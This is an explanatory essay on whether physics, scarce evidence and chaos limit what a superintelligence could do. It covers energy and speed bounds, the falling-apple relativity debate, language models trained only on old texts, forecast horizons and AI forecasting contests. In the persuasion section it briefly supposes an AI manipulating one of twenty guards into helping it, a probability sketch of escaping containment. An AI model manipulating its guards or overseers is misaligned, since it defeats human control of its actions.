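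Ordinary chips also probably couldn't get near Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues estimated that, without a change in their basic design, they could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of five. Much of the energy goes into charging wires. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), four times as much as a whole 16-bit operation. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, chips would become 200 times as efficient in 16 years and would take about 46 years to reach Landauer's limit. AI might speed up the research, but going beyond the factor of 200 would require a different kind of chip.

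The energy figure depends on the physical supply of sunlight and on political choices about how much of it to capture and how much energy to give AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and suppose that this share could grow a hundredfold. They also suppose that solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by 3,000. People now use about 20 trillion watts, and 3,000 times as much would be about a third of all the sunlight that strikes the planet. Capturing the Sun's whole output from space would multiply the supply by another billion.

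### Could a machine think 10,000 times faster?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that physics leaves a great deal of room for faster thought. They do so in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second. If reproducing the work of one neural spike, the pulse by which a brain cell signals, took a thousand switches one after another, a machine could get through a million spikes in sequence every second. Even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so the machine would think 10,000 times faster than a person.

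Yudkowsky and Soares use the thousand switches to make a claim about what is possible on existing transistors once someone knows the right computation to run, not to predict what it takes to simulate a neuron. They admit that nobody knows how much computation it takes to determine whether a neuron fires, although they would be surprised if it required many more than a thousand steps in a row.

Actual AI models are nowhere near 10,000 times human speed. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a data sheet from NVIDIA charts the output of its Rubin systems on a scale that ends at 600 tokens per second for each user. That is about 450 English words per second, or 180 times as fast as a person talks, though speech is a crude measure of thought.

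The main reason is that a model spends much of its time waiting for data. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read 19.2 terabytes per second, so reading the whole memory takes 15 milliseconds. If a model filled that memory and had to read all of it for every token, it could write no more than 67 tokens per second for one user, however fast the transistors switched. Designers partly get around this limit by building models that use only a fraction of their network for each token. Switching speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast current machines think, though the speed argument may well be right about what physics allows.

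Another objection is that brains already use energy very efficiently, which would leave machines little room to improve. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If a lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, a brain performs about 10¹⁵ per second over 30 years, or 5 × 10¹³ per joule. That is seven times better than a site full of Rubin chips but hundreds of thousands of times worse than the Landauer ceiling. Defenders of the brain can fairly reply that this ceiling is unrealistic. Ho and colleagues multiply the minimum energy by 10 to 100 to account for storing bits reliably, and the wires use still more energy.

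Even if no machine could be more energy-efficient than the brain, much faster thinking would still be possible, though it would take a lot of power. A mind that used as much energy per thought as a brain and thought 10,000 times faster would need 200 kilowatts, which is less than one Vera Rubin rack can draw.

Physics does become a serious obstacle at higher speeds. Yudkowsky and Soares write that its laws permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, "if not millions or billions". Light travels 3,000 km in the hundredth of a second between two spikes of a fast neuron. A machine that thinks a million times faster must fit within 3 metres if its parts are to exchange signals between spikes. At a billion times faster, it must fit within 3 millimetres. At the brain's energy per thought, this smaller machine would also give off 20 gigawatts of heat, as much power as twenty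 large power stations produce. Even if it were a million times more efficient, it would give off 20 kilowatts, enough to vaporise it. A machine could be designed to work with longer delays between its parts, and reversible computing might reduce the heat, but the claim about billions still needs much more support than the claim about tens of thousands.

### Why a distant limit proves so little

Landauer's and Lloyd's limits are upper bounds on how many operations a joule or a kilogram could provide, not on what anyone could achieve with them. That depends on whether more computation yields more skill at the task, and on whether anyone can build the devices that skill would require.

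A distant limit also doesn't show that getting closer to it is easy. Since 1905, physicists have known that a kilogram of any fuel contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Burning a kilogram of coal releases about 3 × 10⁷ joules, 3 billion times less. Nobody in 1910 could have deduced from this how much more energy engineers would learn to extract. By 1942, physicists had learned to split uranium nuclei in a controlled way, which releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram, more than a million times as much as burning coal. The remaining factor of about a thousand has hardly changed since then. Nuclear fusion would provide about four times as much energy per kilogram as fission, and nobody has a practical way of getting the rest.

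The Forethought estimate suggests that physics will not stop AI soon, but it is not a forecast. Davidson and colleagues note that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reached a physical limit.

### Claims of impossibility that failed and claims that held

Believers in superintelligence often cite experts who wrongly declared something impossible. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", because the method used at the time took far more energy than it released. Experimenters split atoms by firing protons at them, and nearly all the protons missed. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way around this problem. If a neutron could split a nucleus, and the nucleus released more than one neutron, the reaction would sustain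 itself. The first reactor used such a chain reaction nine years later.

In the autumn of 1903, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a practical flying machine was very unlikely, because doubling its dimensions would multiply its weight by eight but the area of its wings by only four. The Wright brothers flew that December, using a light petrol engine. Newcomb's rule is correct, and engineers still have to account for it, but it only limits the size of an aircraft for a given strength of material and power of engine.

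Other verdicts have held up well. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines, or attempts to square the circle, double the cube or trisect an arbitrary angle with ruler and compass. Nobody has since built a perpetual-motion machine, and mathematicians later proved that all three constructions are impossible. The academy rejected perpetual motion decades before physicists stated the conservation of energy as a general law.

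Rutherford was right about protons and Newcomb was right about heavy engines, but their claims failed because methods they didn't know about worked. The ban on perpetual motion rules out the result by any method, so a cleverer design doesn't help. There were also hints in nature that both failed claims were wrong. Birds are heavier than air and fly, and Rutherford knew that radium gives off energy from its atoms for centuries. But nobody has ever found perpetual motion of the forbidden kind in nature.

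A claim that something is impossible by any method can still be wrong. Von Neumann's guess about the minimum energy needed for a logical operation covered every possible computer, but it was wrong because he had not derived it from an established law. Landauer's narrower limit, which applies only to erasing information, follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Nobody has a good count of how often claims of impossibility fail, because people remember the embarrassing failures and forget the cranks who were rightly turned away.

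By these standards, a sceptic can very safely say that a superintelligence will never signal faster than light. Richard Windsor's claim that the laws of physics will prevent the dystopian predictions from coming true is much more like Rutherford's, unless he can name the law. For instance, no known law of physics forbids an AI from remaking the economy within months.

But a claim like Rutherford's can stay true for a long time. The Sun shows that fusion is possible, yet physicists have worked on fusion reactors since the 1950s without putting one into commercial service. A prediction in 1955 that fusion would not power a single city within fifty years would have been right, even though no law of physics supported it.

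## How much can be learned from little evidence

The laws of physics allow a superintelligence to do a great deal of thinking, but it would also need evidence. People learned most of what they know about nature by measuring it, so a sceptic can argue that even a brilliant machine would soon run out of data. Whether the sceptic is right depends on how much a very good reasoner could learn from a little evidence. The best-known claim about this involves a falling apple.

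In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would have Einstein's "under direct consideration". If it saw a bent blade of grass, it might guess the theory from a single frame.

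Most of the essay is a story about an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, sending about one bit per second. After six weeks people have received roughly half a megabyte, which forms a grid of numbers. Over years of analysis, and with the help of later grids, they work out much of the physics of another universe, whose slow-witted inhabitants sent the message. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from finite data, but complains that people assume it must be close to what they are used to. He compares it to the power of a supernova, which is limited but still enormous.

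The story's scientists could also produce theories by thinking, but they needed new data to choose between them. After ten years of work on the first grid, they still had two kinds of theory. One treated the grid as a projection of a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change according to fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the second grid were enough to discredit the leading automaton theories, and the third grid led to a major revision of the winning theory. The story is also fiction, so its author decided how much the scientists could work out.

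### Thinking of a theory and having grounds to believe it

Yudkowsky might mean only that the AI would think of general relativity, which is plausible. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann described curved spaces of any number of dimensions in 1854, six decades before Einstein used them in a theory of gravity, and a mind that explored mathematics for its own sake might well do the same. But the idea would then come from mathematics and have very little to do with the apple.

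The bolder claim is that the frames would give the AI grounds to take general relativity seriously. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputed this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He took Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a decent one after a frame of an apple and a frame of grass, which is somewhat more than Yudkowsky wrote. But titotal is right that just writing down the equations would achieve little, because random typing could produce them too. The frames have to help the AI tell which equations describe its world.

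He grants that the AI could learn a lot very quickly. Suppose the apple turns slightly between two frames. Marks near its middle move further across the picture than marks near its edge, some marks vanish on one side, and new ones appear on the other. That is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame allows a first estimate of acceleration. If the apple is at heights x₁, x₂ and x₃ in frames separated by a time t, its acceleration is

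(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / t².

But any three heights fit some constant acceleration exactly, so the AI could not check whether the acceleration was constant until it saw the fourth frame. After a few dozen frames it would be nearly certain, and it would learn almost nothing from later frames. titotal asks what frame 2,001 could add to the first 2,000.

### What a video of apples leaves out

A video of falling apples doesn't show that masses attract one another, which is the central idea of Newton's theory of gravity. Two apples dropped side by side fall at the same rate and do not visibly approach each other. titotal argues that this would look like evidence against the theory to an observer who knew nothing about the Earth.

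The apples do attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect. For two apples of 0.1 kg whose centres are half a metre apart, Newton's law gives

F = Gm²/r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1² / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. This is more than ten times titotal's figure, apparently because he forgot to divide by the mass. His conclusion still holds, because each apple would move only 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, which is roughly a millionth of a pixel if one pixel covers a millimetre of the scene. Alone in empty space, the apples would take about 29 hours to meet, not the five days he calculated.

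Air is a much bigger problem. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is 7 billion times the gravitational pull of the other apple. Watching more videos might not help, because two apples change the flow of air around them, which could push them very slightly together every time. To measure the attraction, someone has to isolate it from everything else, which nobody would do by accident while filming apples. Henry Cavendish did it in 1798 by hanging small lead balls from a wire near two larger ones of about 160 kg each, in a closed room that he observed from outside through a telescope.

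The AI would also have to choose among rival explanations of the fall. The ground might exert the same downward pull on everything, objects might have some unseen property like electric charge, or things might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires the large assumption that an object outside the picture is some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in it. It also requires the pull to weaken with distance, but over a drop of two metres, that weakening changes the apple's position by only about 0.2 micrometres, or a five-thousandth of a pixel.

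Another of titotal's rival hypotheses is that the camera is on a spaceship accelerating upwards. This one is awkward for his argument, because Einstein began from almost the same idea, that a person in a closed box cannot tell steady acceleration from gravity. An AI that thought of the spaceship would have taken a step towards inventing general relativity, though it still couldn't tell from the video whether the camera was on a spaceship or a planet.

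### When two theories predict the same pixels

Bayes's rule states how evidence should change the odds between two theories, A and B:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if A is true) / P(evidence if B is true).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a picture is ten times as probable under A as under B, seeing it multiplies the odds on A by ten. If the picture is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. More thought can reveal an unnoticed difference between two theories' predictions, but if they predict the same pixels, further thought about those pixels cannot show which theory is right.

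Newton's theory and general relativity are in that position when the evidence is three frames of a falling apple. Near the Earth's surface, the relativistic correction is a fraction of order GM/Rc², or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where M and R are the Earth's mass and radius. At 30 frames per second, an apple released in the first frame has fallen 2.2 cm by the third. The correction to that distance is about a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. A pixel covering one millimetre is 65 million times wider than the correction.

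Watching more apples would not solve this problem either. Suppose each video measured the acceleration to within 1 percent, with independent errors. Averaging N videos divides the error by √N, so reducing it to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 200 trillion videos. At one video per second, filming them would take more than 6 million years. Even then, the AI could attribute a very slightly faster fall to a very slightly heavier planet.

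In his essay, Yudkowsky accepts that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it is uncorrelated with, and that one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. He disagrees with titotal about how much in a picture is correlated with the laws of physics.

Here titotal showed his readers a picture of an apple and one of grass, and asked them to work out how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them, without first telling them that both were generated by computer programs that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. This shows that a convincing picture of an apple can exist without either theory behind it, so seeing one is weak evidence for either. It doesn't quite prove his case, because the artists were imitating real apples and lived in a world where relativity holds.

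Because the predictions are the same, the AI's ignorance is also harmless for a while. Assuming constant acceleration is enough to predict anything a webcam can show. The ignorance would matter if the AI launched navigation satellites, because relativity makes their clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks at the ground. Without a correction, the positions the satellites gave would drift by roughly 11 km a day. The AI would discover its mistake quickly, but only after it had clocks in orbit.

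### Three replies on behalf of the superintelligence

Some defenders of Yudkowsky compare the size of the theory with the size of the picture. In a suitable notation, general relativity probably fits in less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, while one uncompressed high-definition frame holds about 50 million bits. But most of those bits describe details such as the spots on the apple. As titotal points out, you learn no more from a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on than from a toy one. The equations alone also do not predict any pixels, so the AI would have to add a description of the camera, the light and the planet to whatever theory of gravity it chose.

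The argument from size works better as a claim about what the AI should believe before it sees anything. Yudkowsky measures the limits of inference by Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and halves its weight for each extra bit needed to state it. No real machine can carry it out. If general relativity took 100 bits more to state than Newton's theory, it would start about 10³⁰ times less probable, and evidence that both predict equally well would leave it there. Defenders reply that it may not be longer. Einstein's equation is just

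G_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν,

where the left side describes the curvature of space and time and the right side the matter and energy in it. That looks simple only to someone who already finds curved geometry natural, which a superintelligence might. The answer depends on the language in which one writes the theories, and nobody has settled which language is the right one.

A more ingenious reply is that the fall is the least informative thing in the video. Shadows reveal where the light comes from, and the apple's existence is itself a clue. Under the laws known before quantum mechanics, electrons circling a nucleus should radiate away their energy and spiral into it, so there could be no stable atoms and no apples. An AI that inferred quantum mechanics from the apple's existence, and also arrived at special relativity, would find general relativity a natural theory of gravity. This might support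 the claim that the AI would consider general relativity, but it gives the AI only weak grounds for believing the theory, because the reasoning begins by assuming that the red patch is made of atoms and is not a drawing. A webcam also reduces the spectrum of light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue. Many different spectra produce the same three numbers, so the video lacks the evidence that might have supported the next step in the reasoning.

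The most important reply for the wider dispute is that a real AI would start from humanity's recorded knowledge, not from three frames. Similarly, o3 could locate a trail in Nepal only because it had learned from many other pictures and texts. titotal accepts this reply and doubts that anyone will find the limits of a two-frame AI very reassuring.

### The evidence Einstein had

Einstein did no experiments to arrive at general relativity, so his case shows how much thought can achieve with other people's observations. One of these was that the point where Mercury passes closest to the Sun shifts a little with each orbit. After astronomers had allowed for the pull of the other planets, about 43 arcseconds of shift per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree, remained unexplained. (titotal gives 38, the first estimate, from 1859.) Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of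 Physics* (2026) stresses that Einstein's theory produced the right number with nothing adjusted to make it fit.

Bayes's rule shows why that matters. Many astronomers had blamed the shift on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. It was a sensible guess, because they had found Neptune in 1846 by the same reasoning. But a planet of unknown mass could have produced almost any shift. Suppose every value from 0 to 100 arcseconds was equally likely on the Vulcan theory, and astronomers could measure the shift to within one arcsecond. The observed value then had a probability of about 1 in 100 on the Vulcan theory and near 1 on general relativity, so a measurement that was already decades old favoured general relativity by a likelihood ratio of about 100.

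Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind draws a discouraging lesson for AI from the same history, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. He argues that AI models learn by reducing the error between their predictions and the data, and that in Einstein's day there was hardly any error to reduce. In his view, a machine would have kept Newton's theory and explained the discrepancy by adding the planet Vulcan. Zahavy thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with them. Einstein reached those assumptions by imagining what a falling man would feel.

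Zahavy is right that the data gave little reason to seek a new theory, but Newton's theory conflicted with special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A reasoner that compared the two theories would have found this conflict without any new measurements, but it would still have needed the century of work on electricity, magnetism and light that led to special relativity. The history therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that people could get much more out of existing evidence, and also titotal's view that doing so takes a lot of evidence.

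### Training a machine on old physics

An obvious test of Zahavy's view is whether an AI can rediscover relativity. Modern language models are useless for this because their training data includes accounts of Einstein's work, and hiding the names does not solve the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) compared five pairs of rival theories, three from the history of science and two invented. It had to pick the theory in each pair that reinterpreted the existing facts. It was right 87 percent of the time with the real names, but 48 percent with the names replaced, about what guessing would give.

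The exception was the pair of Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. The model chose correctly every time, with or without the names, because it could recognise the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2). Lorentz's finished theory and Einstein's predicted the same results for the experiments of the time, and physicists came to prefer Einstein's largely because it didn't need an aether that nobody could detect.

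A cleaner test requires a model that has never been trained on text about relativity, and by 2026 several groups had trained models only on old texts. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers published before 1905. Its knowledge includes Lorentz's theory of the electron and Max Planck's early work, but not special relativity or the photon, so it starts roughly where Einstein did. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model whose knowledge stops in 1913, after special relativity but two years before Einstein completed the general theory. The 13-billion-parameter model in *Introducing talkie* was trained on 260 billion tokens written before 1931, which is too late to test either theory.

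Such models make a fair test of rediscovery possible, but a failure would prove little because they are tiny by current standards. The best modern models learn from trillions of tokens, and there may not be enough surviving text from before 1905 to train a strong one. A success would need checking for leaks of later text, because a reprint of an 1890 textbook can carry a preface from 1950. Luo and colleagues filtered their texts for such leaks and built a set of 2,344 historical events to test both their model's knowledge and whether that knowledge stopped at its cut-off date. The questioner can also give the answer away, because someone who knows relativity will know which experiments to mention and which to leave out, and choosing them was a large part of the work in 1905.

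Shalyt, Regev and colleagues judged in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) that AI had not yet produced a new theory of that depth by July 2026. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and count general relativity among the frameworks. They found examples of AI contributing solutions and equations, but put only a question mark under frameworks. In their view, AI predicts best where data is plentiful, while the deepest theories have often begun where data was scarce or misunderstood.

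Calculation within known theories is no longer much of an obstacle. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world-class expert nearly a day. The physicists who set the problems at first marked several of its correct answers wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions. But the problems required only known methods and had checkable answers.

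### New results from other people's data

It can be hard to tell how much an AI has added to the evidence it was given. Suppose that a laboratory has studied a group of enzymes for years and shares its unpublished findings with an AI, which then works out what the enzymes do. The discovery would depend on the laboratory's research, but the AI could still have contributed to it, just as Einstein explained Mercury's orbit using other people's measurements. To judge the AI's contribution, one would have to know what the laboratory had already concluded and how long it would have needed to work out the rest without help.

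In some fields, nobody has the data needed to choose between theories. Physicists have several candidate theories of quantum gravity, which would unite general relativity with quantum mechanics, and Science 2.0 points out that no experiment yet picks out one of them. Quantum-gravity effects should become strong only at energies about a quadrillion times higher than the Large Hadron Collider reaches. An AI might well propose a better candidate than string theory. It might also think of an indirect test that physicists have missed, but somebody would still have to carry it out.

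## Chaos, forecasting and persuasion

A mind with all the right theories would still need to know the present state of the world to predict the future. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. If it could also analyse that information, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past.

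Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, suggest that this picture lies behind some of the confidence that a superintelligence could excel at almost anything. They answer Laplace with chaos theory. Because small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, knowing the laws exactly doesn't help for long if you know the starting point only approximately, and no instrument is perfectly precise. Even with ideal instruments, quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it until it changes events that people can see. (Computational irreducibility, the idea that nobody can work out what some processes will do faster than by running them, is a separate limit.)

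### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Suppose that a forecaster's measurements are off by a small amount δ. In a chaotic system the error after time t is about δe^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

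T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Errors double every (ln 2)/λ days. If they double every 1.5 days, λ is 0.693/1.5, or 0.46 per day. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by (ln 1,000)/0.46, or about 15 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 15 days. Extending the forecast by a year would require reducing the initial error by a factor of about 10⁷³, which is far larger than the number of atoms in the Earth (about 10⁵⁰).

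A more intelligent forecaster can reduce δ, for example by working out where to put the instruments or by inferring more from their readings. But the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of δ, so even enormous improvements extend it only slightly. This is one of the few cases in which a sceptic can prove that the returns to intelligence are low.

For the weather, the limit may be even stricter. Heninger and Johnson write that after about 10 days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the location's past climate. According to the formula, good enough measurements could extend this horizon as far as forecasters liked. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist and a founder of modern chaos theory, argued in 1969 that this might be impossible because errors grow faster at smaller scales. An error about a gust can spoil the forecast for a single cloud within an hour or so, while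 an error about a storm takes days to spoil the forecast for a continent. Measuring at each finer scale therefore gains forecasters less time than the one before.

These gains can add up to a finite total. Suppose that an error takes five days to spread to the largest weather systems from features half their size. Suppose also that each further halving of size multiplies the time by 0.63, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. Even if forecasters could measure infinitely many of these scales, the total would be

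5 + 5(0.63) + 5(0.63)² + … = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

The five-day figure is only an illustration, but studies with detailed weather models also point to a limit of about two weeks. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes can be usefully forecast about 10 days ahead, and that reducing the initial error tenfold would extend this by up to 5 days.

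Weather models that learn from past data have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be forecast. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind. They took forecasts for 2020 and adjusted the starting conditions until the forecasts best matched the weather that followed. This reduced the average error at 10 days by 86 percent, and the forecasts still had some skill after 30 days. Nobody could use the method for a real forecast, because it requires knowing the outcome. The result shows at most that GraphCast would do far better from some other starting conditions. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 percent, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for faults in GraphCast.

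Such models may also be unable to test the limit at all. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig gave Pangu-Weather two starting points that differed very slightly. In simulations based on physics, such tiny differences grow very fast at first, but in Pangu-Weather they did not. A model with this flaw would make the atmosphere look predictable without limit even if it isn't. With starting errors as large as those in today's forecasts, Pangu-Weather behaved much like the physical models, so the flaw need not make its everyday forecasts worse. The limit of about two weeks probably stands, although the evidence for it comes mostly from theory and simulation.

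### Control without detailed prediction

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that someone who wants a particular result often doesn't need to forecast the details. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but a builder can put up a roof that works either way. A pilot in turbulent air levels a wing when she notices it has dropped, so she has to be right only about the next second or two and doesn't need to predict each gust.

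The formula for the horizon shows why frequent correction works. If errors double every 1.5 days, they grow by 59 percent in a day. A controller who removes more than 37 percent of the error each day therefore reduces it faster than it grows, and can keep the system near its target indefinitely without forecasting more than a day ahead.

Chaos can make a system easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s NASA redirected the spacecraft ISEE-3 towards a comet that its designers had never meant it to visit. The spacecraft had little fuel, but flight controllers used small engine burns to arrange a series of passes by the Moon, whose gravity caused most of the change in course. The spacecraft flew through the comet's tail in 1985.

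But this kind of control requires good measurements, a way to act on the system and enough time to act again before the errors grow. Spacecraft meet all three conditions, while the atmosphere currently meets none. A butterfly might change where a storm strikes next month, but a superintelligence couldn't use one to choose the location, because that would require a forecast that chaos prevents. It would have to keep measuring and pushing, probably in a great many places. If it could no longer do so, its control over the details would last no longer than its forecasts stayed accurate.

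Robust design has limits too. A builder doesn't need to predict next year's weather because she knows the range of weather to expect. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems, even the averages and the range change unpredictably. In such a system, a design that suited past conditions might fail.

Other minds can deliberately resist control. In rock-paper-scissors, a child who chooses each move by rolling a die will, on average, win a third of the games, lose a third and draw a third, even against a superintelligence. But few real contests restrict both sides to three moves, and people who run companies or armies can't make every decision by rolling a die.

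### Are people too chaotic to manipulate?

The brain might contain some randomness of this sort without anyone intending it. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not others. It is an open question whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny uncertainties into different decisions, but they think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. That would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

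They may well be right about precise, long-term control. But a manipulator can usually succeed with less control than that. A con artist doesn't know what the victim will say next, but he can listen to the answer and adjust, as the pilot does with her wings. He can also rely on habits and wishes that change slowly, and if one person resists he can try another. If an AI needed the help of any one of 20 guards, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of giving in, it would succeed 88 percent of the time, even if it couldn't predict which guards would give in.

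Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* presents a more general argument that unpredictability limits intelligence. According to this argument, a planner who looks further ahead has to consider exponentially more possibilities, while noise makes the planner's models steadily less reliable, so past some point extra intelligence would be of little use. Sotala takes this seriously because he defines intelligence largely as the ability to predict which actions will achieve one's goals. But he answers that a limit on prediction gives no reason to think humans are close to it.

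He also gives a reason to think that in some fields they aren't. Weather forecasters and chess masters become very good at their work, while intelligence analysts and stock brokers tend not to. One cause is feedback, since a weather forecaster finds out within a day or so whether she was right and can practise the same task thousands of times. Experts who have had little feedback may do poorly because they have had too little practice, rather than because nobody could predict the outcomes. Someone has to build a better forecaster to find out which explanation is right.

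### A predicted ceiling on forecasting

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named two tasks on which they thought people were already close to the best possible performance. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue more broadly that AI is a normal technology, like electricity. They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, but attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most tasks. They argue that on many other tasks, much of the error is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that human performance is "essentially near that limit".

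Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They gave no date and did not define "meaningfully".

The vagueness of "meaningfully" matters because of the way people score forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, given everything anyone could know beforehand. A forecaster who gives it a probability of q can expect a score of

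0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

The 0.21 is the irreducible error. A forecaster who says 60 percent adds only 0.01 to it, so by this measure she is very close to the limit. But a small gap in the score can be worth a lot of money. If a betting market also charges 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar when the event happens, someone who knows the true chance can expect a profit of 10 cents, or 17 percent.

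The irreducible error also depends on what information a forecaster can find. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, describes how Preseen's AI read Amharic election results in the Ethiopian election board's files and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. A person could do this too, but few would do it for every question.

For most of the past year, the best human forecasters still outperformed AI. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting contests, announced in February that its professional forecasters were better than any AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. The professionals also won a contest with 173 AI forecasters that Metaculus held between January and April.

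AIs have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that is open to people and AIs. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Preseen's AI came third in the spring of 2026, behind two humans. Metaculus users then gave an AI a 15 percent chance of winning the summer Cup, which an AI won on 5 September. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AIs took the top two places.

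Luck plays a large part in a contest of fifty questions. Partway through the summer, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen's AI had fallen to 40th. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that AIs held five of the top ten places at one point. If ten entrants were equally skilled and five of them were AIs, AIs would take the top two places 22 percent of the time. The September result is therefore good evidence that the best AIs are about as good as the best humans who entered, but weak evidence that they are better.

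A larger test gave a similar result. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Parity here means the difference was too small to detect. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that many of the questions are about series such as share prices and temperatures, which have plenty of past data for AI to use, while Good Judgment's clients ask about new situations with little data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the objection is reasonable and applies directly to a prediction about geopolitics.

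Stories of AI forecasters making fortunes are harder to interpret. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. People hear about such a gain because it is exceptional. An AI could make it without better judgment than the best humans have, because it can check hundreds of small markets for mistaken prices, while a person might need hours for each. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't do it again because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

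None of this refutes the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor stated it, because the Cup's questions are not all geopolitical, its human entrants compete as individuals, and the professionals won the Metaculus contest in the spring. The results don't confirm the prediction either. AI has to reach the human level before it can either stop there or go far beyond it, and it seems to have done so only this summer, so the useful evidence will come from the next year or two.

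In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander tried to estimate how much forecasting can still improve. He was answering Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study that found prediction markets were only 3 percent more accurate than simple statistical models for sports and 6 percent for film revenues. Reeves thinks this may mean that little predictable variation remains. Alexander replied that sports leagues work hard to keep their games unpredictable, for example by capping team payrolls. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, professionals' Brier scores were 0.13 points better than the score from always guessing 50 percent, about three times the corresponding margin in sports.

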